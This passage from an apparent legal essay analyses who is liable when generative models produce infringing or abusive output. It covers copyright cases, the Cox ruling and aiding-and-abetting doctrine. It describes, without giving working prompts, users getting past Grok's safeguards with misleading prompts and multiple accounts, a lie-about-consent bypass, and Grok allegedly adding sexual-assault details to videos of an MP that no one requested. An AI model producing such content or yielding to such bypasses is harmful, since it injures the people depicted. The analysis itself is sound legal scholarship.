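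The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision let subscribers record television programs on its servers instead of on a box at home. When a subscriber picked a program with the remote control, Cablevision's equipment made and stored a copy. Television and film companies sued, and the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Cablevision. The court reasoned that the subscriber made the copy, just as the owner of an ordinary video recorder does. The judges distinguished asking an employee, who then decides to operate a copier, from giving a command to a system that carries it out automatically.

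Cablevision had built the system and chosen which channels subscribers could record, but the court considered this too remote from the making of any particular copy. It left open whether someone could be directly liable for contributing enough to an infringing copy that another person made. The parties had also agreed to keep secondary liability out of the case, so the ruling doesn't show that Cablevision would have escaped every claim.

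Justice Scalia's dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) offers a more useful test to apply to generative models. Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers through thousands of tiny antennas. The Supreme Court majority held Aereo directly liable because it so closely resembled a cable company, and thought it unimportant that each stream began with a subscriber's click. Scalia, joined by two other justices, argued that direct liability should depend on who chooses the content. A copy shop's customers bring their own originals, whereas a video-on-demand service chooses the films it offers.

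The image editor falls between these examples. Its user brings a photograph, as the copy shop's customer does, but the model computes the nude body from what it learned from training images. The company selected those images, but it didn't select the body itself from a catalog. When Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, they alleged that it works like a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. The comparison is clever because a vending machine responds to the customer automatically, but its owner decides what goes in it. It is more convincing when the model closely reproduces a famous character than when it combines elements from thousands of sources in a way that nobody planned.

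Without the volition rule, anyone who owned a photocopier would be liable for every customer's copying, because direct infringement requires no fault. This reason for the rule is weaker in areas of law that require fault, and a court hearing a privacy claim does not have to adopt the rule. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the federal appeals court in California treated volition as another name for proximate causation, meaning a sufficiently direct causal link. On that reading, the rule raises Hart and Honoré's question again.

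### Two European courts look at training

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London each rejected a developer's argument that its users were responsible for the output.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs largely intact when asked for them. OpenAI argued that the person who enters the prompt produces the output and must answer for it. The Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible instead. It reasoned that simple prompts had been enough to get the lyrics and that OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models on it and operated them, so the models had decisively influenced the content. The court also held that the models contained copies of the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

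In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty complained that some pictures from Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, carried versions of its watermarks. Getty had also sued over copied photographs in the output, but it dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts involved. Stability argued that users controlled the output, including the watermarks, through their prompts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because the watermarks came from the training images and the company that trained the model was the one that could have kept them out. She found trademark infringement involving some early versions of the model, but described the infringement as "historic and extremely limited in scope".

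The Munich and London courts gave most weight to who controlled the training, whereas the Cablevision court gave most weight to who issued the command. They differed partly because a trained model can already produce the lyrics or the watermark before anyone uses it, while a video recorder contains no programs until a subscriber records one.

Neither ruling directly covers harm that a user requested. A parent who asks for the words of a birthday song may be doing nothing wrong, and nobody wanted the watermarks. The reasoning carries over to some extent, since xAI also trained and operates Grok. But the lyrics were already in the model, whereas a user who wants a fake nude of a particular colleague has to supply the colleague's face, so the user contributes more than in either case.

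### xAI against its user, and an MP against xAI

Two lawsuits from the summer of 2026 give opposite accounts of who was responsible for what Grok produced. In July, xAI sued a user, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that Harwood uploaded non-sexual photographs of adults and children and tried to get Grok to make them explicit (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*). He also allegedly opened several accounts and wrote "misleading prompts" to get around Grok's "built-in safeguards" (Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*).

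The complaint also calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reported. The two descriptions are in tension. A typewriter is a neutral tool because it types whatever anyone wants. A company that builds safeguards into its product has accepted that it can control some of the output, so the quality of those safeguards matters. Tech Brew found it unclear what Grok's safeguards consisted of.

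xAI's legal claim is for breach of contract. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes the terms of service, which forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualizing children. The terms also contain an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover xAI's costs if other people sue over what the user generated. xAI wants the court to enforce that promise.

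An indemnity moves money between the company and the user, but it doesn't bind the victims, who never agreed to it. Even if xAI wins, anyone in Harwood's pictures could still sue xAI. The indemnity is most valuable if a court holds xAI liable, but it may be hard to enforce. In a separate privacy suit, a California federal judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens gave no reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Harwood could try a similar argument.

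Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI is also being sued in several courts over the same question. One of the people suing is Jess Asato, a British Labour MP. In January 2026 she publicly condemned the use of Grok to undress women, and users responded by prompting it for sexual images of her. She sued xAI in the High Court in London in June. The Next Web's *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* described the case as a question of authorship, namely whether the maker of such an image is the user or the company that built the machine.

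Asato's legal grounds may allow the court to avoid that question. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that she is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and that her pleading names xAI as the *controller*, meaning a party that decides why and how to process personal data. There can be more than one controller. If several are responsible for the same damage, each owes the victim the full amount, and whoever pays can then recover a share from the others. This is very close to Kiener's account.

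Asato blames Grok's design. She alleges that, under Grok's system prompt, the model had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and was to "assume good intent", so it accepted requests that other chatbots would refuse. She also alleges that xAI had weakened earlier filters. One video, made from a television interview she gave, shows a group of men assaulting her. According to the pleading, the video includes actions that no user requested, such as pulling up her clothing.

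The claim faces legal obstacles. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) noted that nobody had yet tested English privacy and data protection law on the output of a generative model. Asato's solicitor, Lucie Audibert, told Computer Weekly that the argument would probably be about whether a fake image counts as an image of the victim, in which she can expect privacy (*Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case*, 2026). The company, by then named SpaceXSI, has since filed a defense denying liability (*Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026).

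The claimants also want different remedies. xAI wants a Texas court to ban Harwood from using Grok, while Asato wants an order that would make xAI delete the images of her and change Grok so that it can't produce more of them. Both could win, because Harwood may have broken his contract by tricking Grok, and xAI may have wronged Asato by building a model that produced such images for other users without being tricked.

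### How far the output exceeds the request

The difference between the two suits depends largely on how much each output contains that the user didn't ask for and how hard the user had to work to get it.

| Case | Did the output exceed the request? | How much work did the user do? |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | No, the prompts asked for the lyrics | Very little |
| *Getty v. Stability AI* | Yes, nobody asked for watermarks | The parties disagreed |
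| *xAI v. Harwood*, as xAI alleges | Apparently not | Enough to get around safeguards |
| *Asato v. xAI*, as Asato alleges | Yes, in at least one video | Little, because Grok accepted plain requests |

Every generated image contains details that nobody specified. A user who asks for a fake nude leaves the pose and lighting to the model but can hardly disown them afterwards, because a request for something harmful includes permission to fill in the ordinary details. Unrequested content affects whose act the output is only when it makes the wrong worse or turns an innocent request into a wrong, as when a user asks for a picture of someone in a swimsuit and the model produces a nude.

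When the output goes beyond the request in this way, the developer can't use Hart and Honoré's argument, because no deliberate human choice breaks the causal chain. If Asato proves that nobody asked Grok to show men pulling up her clothing, xAI can't attribute that action to the users who prompted the video. xAI could answer that people who request a scene of sexual assault implicitly ask for whatever such a scene contains. That reply would be plausible for some details, depending on the exact wording of the prompts. The *Getty* judgment suggests that a court might also ask who could have kept the extra content out.

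The developer is responsible for more when the output goes beyond the request, but the users are no less responsible. They requested an assault, and anyone who posted the finished video after watching it also adopted the additions as their own.

### What a jailbreak changes

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. It seems to shift blame from the developer to the user, and xAI's complaint against Harwood depends on that intuition. If Kiener and Zimmerman are right, the user's extra wickedness doesn't itself reduce the developer's blame. A better explanation is that a difficult jailbreak is evidence of the developer's care. If the decorator had locked the door and the thief had broken a window, the thief would have been about as guilty as before, but the decorator would have done his job.

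A jailbreak therefore proves little by itself about whose act the output was. The word covers everything from an elaborate technical attack to a one-line lie. Suppose that an image editor refuses to undress people until the user types that the person in the photograph has consented. A user who lies has deceived the company, but the company chose to rely on a statement that it couldn't check and that any wrongdoer would readily make. At the other extreme, Microsoft sued a group in 2024 that it accused of stealing access keys and hacking its image generator. Tech Brew compared the Harwood case with that suit. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. If the allegations are true, Harwood got the images by typing prompts into the product that xAI offered.

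The effort needed to get past a safeguard also changes over time. The first person to find a jailbreak may spend weeks on it, but once it is on a public forum, anyone can paste it in seconds. A developer that learns of a published jailbreak and leaves it working is in much the same position as company B, which knows about the misuse and changes nothing. Courts should therefore look at how hard the safeguards were to defeat when the user got the output, and what the company knew by then.

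Developers have already used the effort argument in copyright cases. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use. Stability objected that Getty had contrived some of its prompts, and the judge looked for evidence that real users in Britain would have encountered the watermarks. The argument is a sensible check on claimants who manufacture an output to sue over it, but it is weaker against a victim like Asato, who didn't write the prompts and is complaining about images that other people made.

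How much effort a developer should put into preventing an output depends on the harm it would do. A developer might reasonably stop improving a filter against rude limericks once it takes a user an hour to get past it. An hour's work is a very weak barrier to sexual images of children, because some people will gladly put in the hour, and each success injures someone.

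## When is the maker of a general-purpose tool liable for its users' wrongs?

If a court treats the output as the user's act, the company behind the model can be liable only through its connection to that act. The company will usually reply that most people use its product lawfully. American courts have tested this reply mainly in copyright cases, since almost any machine that copies can be used lawfully or unlawfully. The claim in these cases is *contributory infringement*, secondary liability for helping or encouraging another person to infringe. Three Supreme Court decisions, about a video recorder, file-sharing software and an internet connection, now largely settle when such a claim succeeds.

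### Sony and the video recorder

Copyright owners sued Sony and several retailers because customers used Sony's Betamax, an early home video recorder, to tape television programs. An appeals court found Sony liable, partly because it thought infringement was the recorder's main or most conspicuous use.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). It held that taping a program to watch at home later was not infringement, so the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The ruling protected Sony even though a customer could also tape programs and sell the copies. The test favors manufacturers because it depends on what a product can do, not on what most buyers do with it.

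The Court borrowed this test from patent law. Someone who sells a part that fits only an infringing machine must intend it to be used for infringement, but the same can't be inferred from selling a video recorder, which has other uses. Sony presumably knew that some customers would infringe, but the Court found no precedent for holding a seller liable on that basis. Sony also couldn't supervise how customers used the recorders, because it had no contact with the machines after they were sold.

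### Grokster and the evidence of intent

Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. People could use it lawfully, but they mostly shared music and films without permission. The companies relied on *Sony*, and an appeals court agreed with them.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court disagreed. Under *Sony*, courts may not infer bad intent from a product's design or uses alone, but they may consider other evidence of intent. A company that actively encourages infringement, such as by advertising an infringing use or teaching people how to infringe, is liable for the infringement that results.

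As Justice Sotomayor later summarized it, the Court relied on three kinds of evidence. The companies had sought out known infringers by advertising to people who had used earlier infringing services. They had built no filters for infringing files. And they earned more when people used the software more, which in practice meant more infringement.

The advertising was the most important of the three. Many honest companies earn more when customers use their products more, and a company may lack a filter because filters are expensive or work badly. The Court added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement cannot establish liability without other evidence of intent. A company whose image generator has no filter and whose income is growing would therefore not be liable as Grokster was unless it had also encouraged copying.

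### Cox and the internet connection

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal file-sharing and traces it to an internet connection. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

Cox responded to infringement notices with warnings and temporary suspensions, and a subscriber faced termination after thirteen notices. It terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The music companies pointed to messages in which employees complained about the notices and preferred to protect subscription income. Cox answered that its system had ended 98 percent of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

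An appeals court threw out the damages but upheld contributory liability, because Cox had kept supplying a service to customers it knew would infringe. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that this decision reflected a rule American appeals courts had used for more than fifty years. The rule required knowledge of the infringement and a *material contribution* to it, meaning substantial help to the infringer.

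On March 25, 2026, all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, however weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

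Thomas stopped there for two main reasons. First, the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the Court was unwilling to go further than its precedents. Second, those precedents had repeatedly rejected liability based on knowledge alone. In 1911, for example, the Court held a film company liable because it had advertised its films for an infringing use, but said it is not enough that a seller knows what a buyer will do and is indifferent to it.

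### Sotomayor's disagreement

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no good reason to rule out a third kind of copyright liability, for aiding and abetting. In most areas of law, someone who aids and abets a wrong can be liable for it. The Court had also said in *Grokster* that *Sony* did not rule out fault-based liability drawn from the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case.

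Sotomayor also objected that the majority had made part of a statute pointless. In 1998 Congress gave internet providers a defense, called a safe harbor, if they cut off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. A provider that faces no liability for serving infringers has no reason to qualify for it. In her example, a customer tells a provider that another company has just disconnected him for years of piracy, and under the majority's rule the provider can still sell him a connection without risking liability.

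Thomas replied that the statute creates defenses and does not itself make anyone liable. He is right, but this doesn't explain why Congress would have written a defense to a claim that could not succeed. Sotomayor has the better reading of *Grokster* too, since Thomas never mentions the passage she relies on. Even so, lower courts have to follow the majority.

Sotomayor would still have ruled for Cox because aiding and abetting requires an intent to help the wrong succeed, as the Court had held in a case about social media companies, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). She accepted that a court can sometimes infer this intent from knowledge. For example, if someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law can treat the giver as having intended the shooting.

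But Cox knew much less than that. A notice identified an internet connection, which might serve a household, a hospital or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers. Cox couldn't tell who had infringed or who would do it again, so Sotomayor concluded that Cox was at most indifferent.

### Companies A to D, before and after

A nude picture of a colleague is mainly a matter for other areas of law, so suppose instead that users ask the four image editors for pictures of a film studio's famous robot and sell T-shirts printed with the results. Company A's filter misses some of these requests. B knows about such requests and changes nothing, C advertises that its editor refuses nothing, and D sells a mode for copying the studio's characters.

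| Company | Contributory liability before *Cox* | Contributory liability after *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unlikely, because it knew only that some users would infringe | No |
| B | Likely, if it knew of particular infringements and kept helping | No |
| C | Yes, if the slogan encouraged infringement | Yes, if the slogan encouraged infringement |
| D | Yes | Yes, if the mode has no substantial lawful use or D promoted it for infringement |

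Only B's position clearly changes. Before *Cox*, a studio could send B a list of infringing pictures and the accounts that requested them, then sue if B kept fulfilling the same requests. Now the list would prove only that B knew about the infringement, which is not enough to make B liable. B would lose this protection if its staff taught users how to get closer copies.

C's liability is less certain than D's, because C's slogan doesn't mention copyright and *Cox* describes inducement as actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. C's lack of filters and its rising income might have strengthened the case against C under *Grokster*. They may count for less now, because Thomas's account of *Grokster* mentions the marketing and the business model but not the missing filters.

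D could argue that the service is its whole editor, which has many lawful uses. A ruling in a case against NVIDIA weakens this argument. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that NVIDIA offered a general toolkit for developing AI, which allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset of pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service. The court considered the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use, so it refused to dismiss the claim. If other courts follow this ruling, D can't defend a mode built for copying by pointing to the editor's lawful features.

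This reasoning would be hard to extend to an ordinary model, though studios might try by calling its ability to draw the robot a separate function. NVIDIA's scripts were written for one purpose, whereas a model usually learns to draw a famous robot in the same training that teaches it to draw other objects.

### Vicarious liability

*Vicarious* liability is a separate kind of secondary liability. In copyright, it applies to someone who has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if they didn't encourage it or know about it.

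The jury in *Cox* also found Cox vicariously liable. The appeals court reversed that finding because Cox gained no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement. The Supreme Court then declined to consider the question, so its decision did not change the rules of vicarious liability.

Developers could be more exposed than internet providers here. Control is easier to prove against a company that can refuse each request before its model responds. Whether the company profits from infringement depends on how it charges. If B sells unlimited use for a flat monthly fee, it earns the same from an infringing user as from anyone else, which is close to Cox's situation. If it charges per picture, it earns money from every infringing T-shirt design. Even company A might then be at risk, although it could answer that it had used its control as well as possible.

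One judge accepted part of this argument early on. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging among other things that Claude gave users copyrighted song lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee ruled that the publishers had adequately alleged that Anthropic profited directly, according to *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025), on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. But she dismissed the claim because they had not identified specific infringements by users. They revised their complaint, and in October she let both the vicarious and the contributory claims proceed, according to *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic’s motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music’s complaint* (2025), on the same blog.

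### Does the rule suit a generative model?

Cox's customers found the songs elsewhere and copied them with other companies' software, while Cox carried the data. Justice Thomas noted that internet providers can't distinguish individual users or directly control what they do. Disconnecting an infringer, Cox's most effective remedy, might also disconnect a whole family or coffee shop.

B, by contrast, makes the pictures and can refuse one request while fulfilling the next. B would probably do worse than Cox even under Sotomayor's approach. If B's staff know that a particular account orders infringing designs every week and keep serving it, B has the specific knowledge that Cox lacked. If they have seen only a monthly total of such orders, B's knowledge is closer to Cox's.

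These differences make B more blameworthy than Cox, but they may not help a claimant with a contributory claim. Thomas describes the limits of what Cox knew as background, and his rule covers any "provider of a service". The rule also rests on *Sony* and *Grokster*, which concerned products that made copies. A court that wanted to exempt generative models from the rule would need a reason that the majority did not give.

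Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others supported Cox in a brief filed by the law firm Mayer Brown, as the firm discloses in its summary, *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicted "profound implications" for generative AI companies.

The fact that a model makes the output helps a claimant more when the claim is for direct infringement. *Cox* doesn't limit that claim, though the claimant must still show volitional conduct. So the decision gives copyright owners a strong reason to argue that a generator resembles Disney's vending machine rather than a copier that customers operate.

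The ruling also has little direct force outside copyright, because it depends on the silence of the Copyright Act and on a particular line of precedents. If a victim of nudification sues under a privacy statute or for an ordinary tort, the rules of that statute or tort apply.

### The suits against AI developers since Cox

Most claimants who relied mainly on what a developer knew have given up. *The New York Times* and other publishers had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of contributing to infringement by ChatGPT's users. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let that claim continue because he found it plausible that users were infringing. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes his reference to "widely publicized" instances.

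After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the *Times*'s contributory infringement claim. The *Times* dropped the claim in June 2026 and tried to bring a different one against Microsoft. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), the newspaper alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it to train OpenAI's models. The *Times* was trying to fit the new rule, because a platform built for one infringing customer might count as tailored to infringement. The alleged infringer was now OpenAI rather than ChatGPT's users.

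In August Judge Stein refused to allow the new claim because the newspapers had not shown good cause to amend their complaints. He also dismissed the old claim with prejudice, so they can't bring it again. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes both orders. The publisher Ziff Davis dropped its claim too, but the judge dismissed the part about newer models, such as GPT-5, without prejudice. Because the publishers had conceded, he did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot.

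The trade site AI Musicpreneur reports that Concord and the other publishers also dropped both secondary claims from their original suit against Anthropic, with prejudice, and later dropped a vicarious claim from a newer suit, without prejudice. *Cox* did not require them to give up vicarious liability, so these withdrawals are weak evidence about whether it remains available. In the newer suit, they redirected their contributory claim from Anthropic to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court’s decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) suggests that the publishers hoped to prove the two founders' intent through their testimony and evidence that Mann had downloaded files from pirate libraries.

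Claims that a toolmaker encouraged infringement have done better. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, the studios allege that MiniMax used generated clips of their characters in its promotional material and sponsored tutorials on making scenes such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. One of MiniMax's co-defendants argued that *Cox* defeated the contributory infringement claim.

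On May 22, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. let the case continue, writing that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026). At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so MiniMax can still contest them. If the studios prove them, MiniMax will resemble Grokster much more than Cox.

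The same studios' dispute with Midjourney is closer. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that it had neither displayed copyrighted material nor encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*). Disney and Warner Bros. answered in August that their complaints contained many allegations of intent and that Midjourney had not addressed vicarious liability in its motion (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney replied on August 25 that the studios were relying partly on other people's conduct and that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement.

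The rule in these cases can, awkwardly, make liability depend on marketing. If two developers sell equally capable models and know equally well that customers use them to copy films, only the one that advertises this use would be liable. A cautious developer can therefore avoid liability by not advertising to infringing customers, while still selling to them.

### Why should lawful uses excuse harmful ones?

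The legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the researcher David Gray Widder think the general-purpose defense is more puzzling than it first appears. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, they ask why a technology's other uses should outweigh its harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when an appeal to generality is persuasive, and apply them to generative AI.

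One reason to accept the excuse, suggested in *Sony*, is that selling a product with many uses reveals little about the seller's intent. But that doesn't help B explain why it kept serving a customer after learning exactly what that customer was doing.

A company also has a reasonable excuse when it can't stop the harmful use without blocking lawful ones. Sony had no way to tell whether a Betamax owner would watch a tape once or sell a hundred copies. An image model can often distinguish harmful requests from lawful ones, because a request for a studio's robot on a T-shirt is recognizably different from a request for an original robot. It can't always do so, since the user may work for the studio or be making a lawful parody.

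Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, none of whom can prevent all misuse of their product. He argues that if creators were liable for misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could make general-purpose tools, and that governments should regulate high-risk applications instead.

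Liability could suppress useful output. Suppose that a user pays B ten cents for a picture that gives other people five dollars' worth of enjoyment, and that such pictures cause a dollar of harm on average because some of them infringe. People are better off overall if B draws the picture. But if B had to pay for the harm, it would lose ninety cents per picture on average, so it would refuse. With complete immunity, however, B would also draw a picture that caused fifty dollars of harm, because it would still earn its ten cents.

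Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, reviewed decades of economic research on such problems and concluded that it does not justify broadly shielding online platforms from liability. Much of the harm falls on people outside the platform, who can't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere. Many wrongdoers have too little money to pay for the damage they cause, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. Platforms also earn money from users' engagement, and AI has made monitoring for harm more feasible. The paper is about platforms, but these points all apply fairly well to hosted models.

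Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a standard of moral responsibility under which a tool's other uses excuse its maker even less. Writing about civilian AI systems that people might use in armed conflict, they argue that those who build and run such systems are responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended. By that standard, A might be responsible even for requests that nobody at the company had noticed.

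Howard's objection is persuasive against making developers liable for every misuse. It is much weaker against liability for misuse that a company knows about and can easily stop, the kind that *Cox* removed for B. A small developer could meet that standard without predicting everything its users might try.

Liability based on knowledge can make it risky to ignore a complaint, so a company may block whatever anyone complains about, including parodies and pictures that copy nothing. Complaints are also easy to send, and MarkMonitor's software produced an average of more than two hundred notices a day for Cox alone. But B can compare a complaint with the picture it made and the prompt that produced it, whereas Cox had only the address of a connection.

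## When does knowing help become aiding and abetting?

The *Cox* decision protects company B from copyright claims based on what it knew, but the people shown in B's fake nudes would not be suing over copyright. They could accuse B of *aiding and abetting* its users, which means helping them consciously and culpably. In cases about social media, guns, classified ads and parcels, American courts have worked out how much more than knowledge this requires, and their answers mostly favor developers.

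### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading American case on aiding and abetting in tort is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch left the house most evenings and came back with antiques, jewelry and precious metals, some of which he melted into ingots in the garage. His partner, Linda Hamilton, had his customers make out checks to her and kept the books, recording the money coming in but no payments to suppliers. Welch killed Michael Halberstam during a burglary. A federal appeals court held Hamilton liable for the killing, although she wasn't there and nobody claimed she knew about it.

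The court required three things. Welch must have committed a wrongful act that injured someone. Hamilton must have been generally aware that she was playing a part in something illegal. She must also have knowingly given substantial help. Whether help is substantial depends on factors such as how much she did, for how long, and in what state of mind. Hamilton met the test because a burglar needs someone to turn stolen goods into usable money. She was also liable for the death because violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary.

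Criminal law is at least as strict, because it usually requires the helper to act with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Courts still quote Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that a helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

English criminal law can require less. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, people commit an offense if they do something capable of helping a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that their act will help. They don't have to want the crime to happen, though the Act excuses those who acted reasonably. English tort law is closer to the American position. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords refused to hold the maker of a twin-cassette recorder liable for its customers' home copying, because the company and the customers had no common plan.

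### Why knowledge usually falls short

In 2017 a terrorist acting for ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers aiding and abetting such attacks. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, that their algorithms recommended its videos to receptive users, and that they removed too few of its accounts.

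In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas's opinion defines aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities, but not that they had taken part in the Reina attack. The companies gave ISIS no special treatment or encouragement. Their algorithms matched any video with any user who was likely to watch it, so the Court considered the algorithms part of a general service.

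Thomas's main worry was how far liability would spread if any knowing help were enough. A bystander who watched a robbery without calling the police, or a mail carrier who delivered a criminal's letters, might be liable. Courts therefore demand strong evidence of a guilty mind when the help was slight or remote, but infer one more readily when it was direct and extraordinary. The family couldn't connect the companies to the Reina attack in particular, so its theory would have made them liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

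A chatbot can be much more directly involved in a crime than the three platforms were. Someone who plans a shooting with a chatbot uses the company's product for the crime itself, but the family never claimed that the attacker had used any of the platforms. Thomas also listed "advising" among the ways of taking part in a crime, and advice is a large part of what chatbots provide. He left open whether a company might be liable for selling especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group, or for deliberately promoting one group's content. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurrence that the common-law principles in the opinion "do not necessarily translate to other contexts". State courts, which make most American tort law, therefore have some room to differ.

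### The gunmakers and the rogue dealers

Two years later the Court applied the same approach to manufacturers. Mexico had sued seven American gun companies over weapons that traffickers bought in the United States and delivered to drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most suits against gunmakers over criminal misuse, except when a company knowingly breaks gun-sale laws. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales. It alleged that a small minority of dealers made most of the sales to traffickers, and that the manufacturers knew which dealers these were and kept supplying them to increase profits.

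In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that gunmakers had aided and abetted illegal gun sales. Justice Kagan contrasted the gunmakers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

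The gunmakers had done nothing like this. They sold to wholesalers, who sold to the dealers, and they treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. Mexico hadn't named the dishonest dealers or given good reason to think that the gunmakers could. Kagan also doubted that selling to a known rogue dealer, "without more", could ever count as aiding and abetting.

Mexico also accused the companies of deliberately ignoring what dealers did. Kagan treated their failure to supervise dealers as an omission, and omissions rarely count as aiding and abetting unless the law imposes a separate duty to act. Mexico complained, too, that criminals could scratch off the guns' serial numbers. Kagan replied that failing to improve the design did not show that the companies had joined in the crimes. Leaving a filter out of an image editor is a similar omission, so on its own it would be weak evidence of aiding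 and abetting.

On this reasoning, B probably doesn't aid and abet its users if it knows only that many of them request fake nudes. Its defense is weaker if its staff have identified a user who requests fake nudes of the same colleague every week, because B then deals directly with someone it knows is doing this. Even then, Kagan's doubt about known rogue dealers suggests that a court might require more than that. An automatic discount for every heavy user probably wouldn't be enough. But if a salesperson saw what the user was making and offered them a cheaper bulk plan, B would be in much the same position as Direct Sales.

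### Backpage and FedEx

Two federal prosecutions show what the extra evidence might look like. Prosecutors accused both Backpage, the classified-advertising site, and FedEx, the courier, of knowingly making money from other people's crimes. In 2018 they charged seven people from Backpage with crimes that included facilitating prostitution under the Travel Act. The Travel Act charges weren't technically for aiding and abetting, but they required a similar intent to promote the crime. The indictment alleged that Backpage staff published ads after removing explicit offers of sex for money, and that they capped the number of reports the company sent to a national center for missing and exploited children.

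In the FedEx indictment, prosecutors relied more on warnings that allegedly came from two federal agencies and Congress. They also alleged that FedEx kept shipping for some of the online pharmacies after learning of arrests and convictions.

Just Security explains the different outcomes by three signs of purpose, and suggests what each might look like at an AI company.

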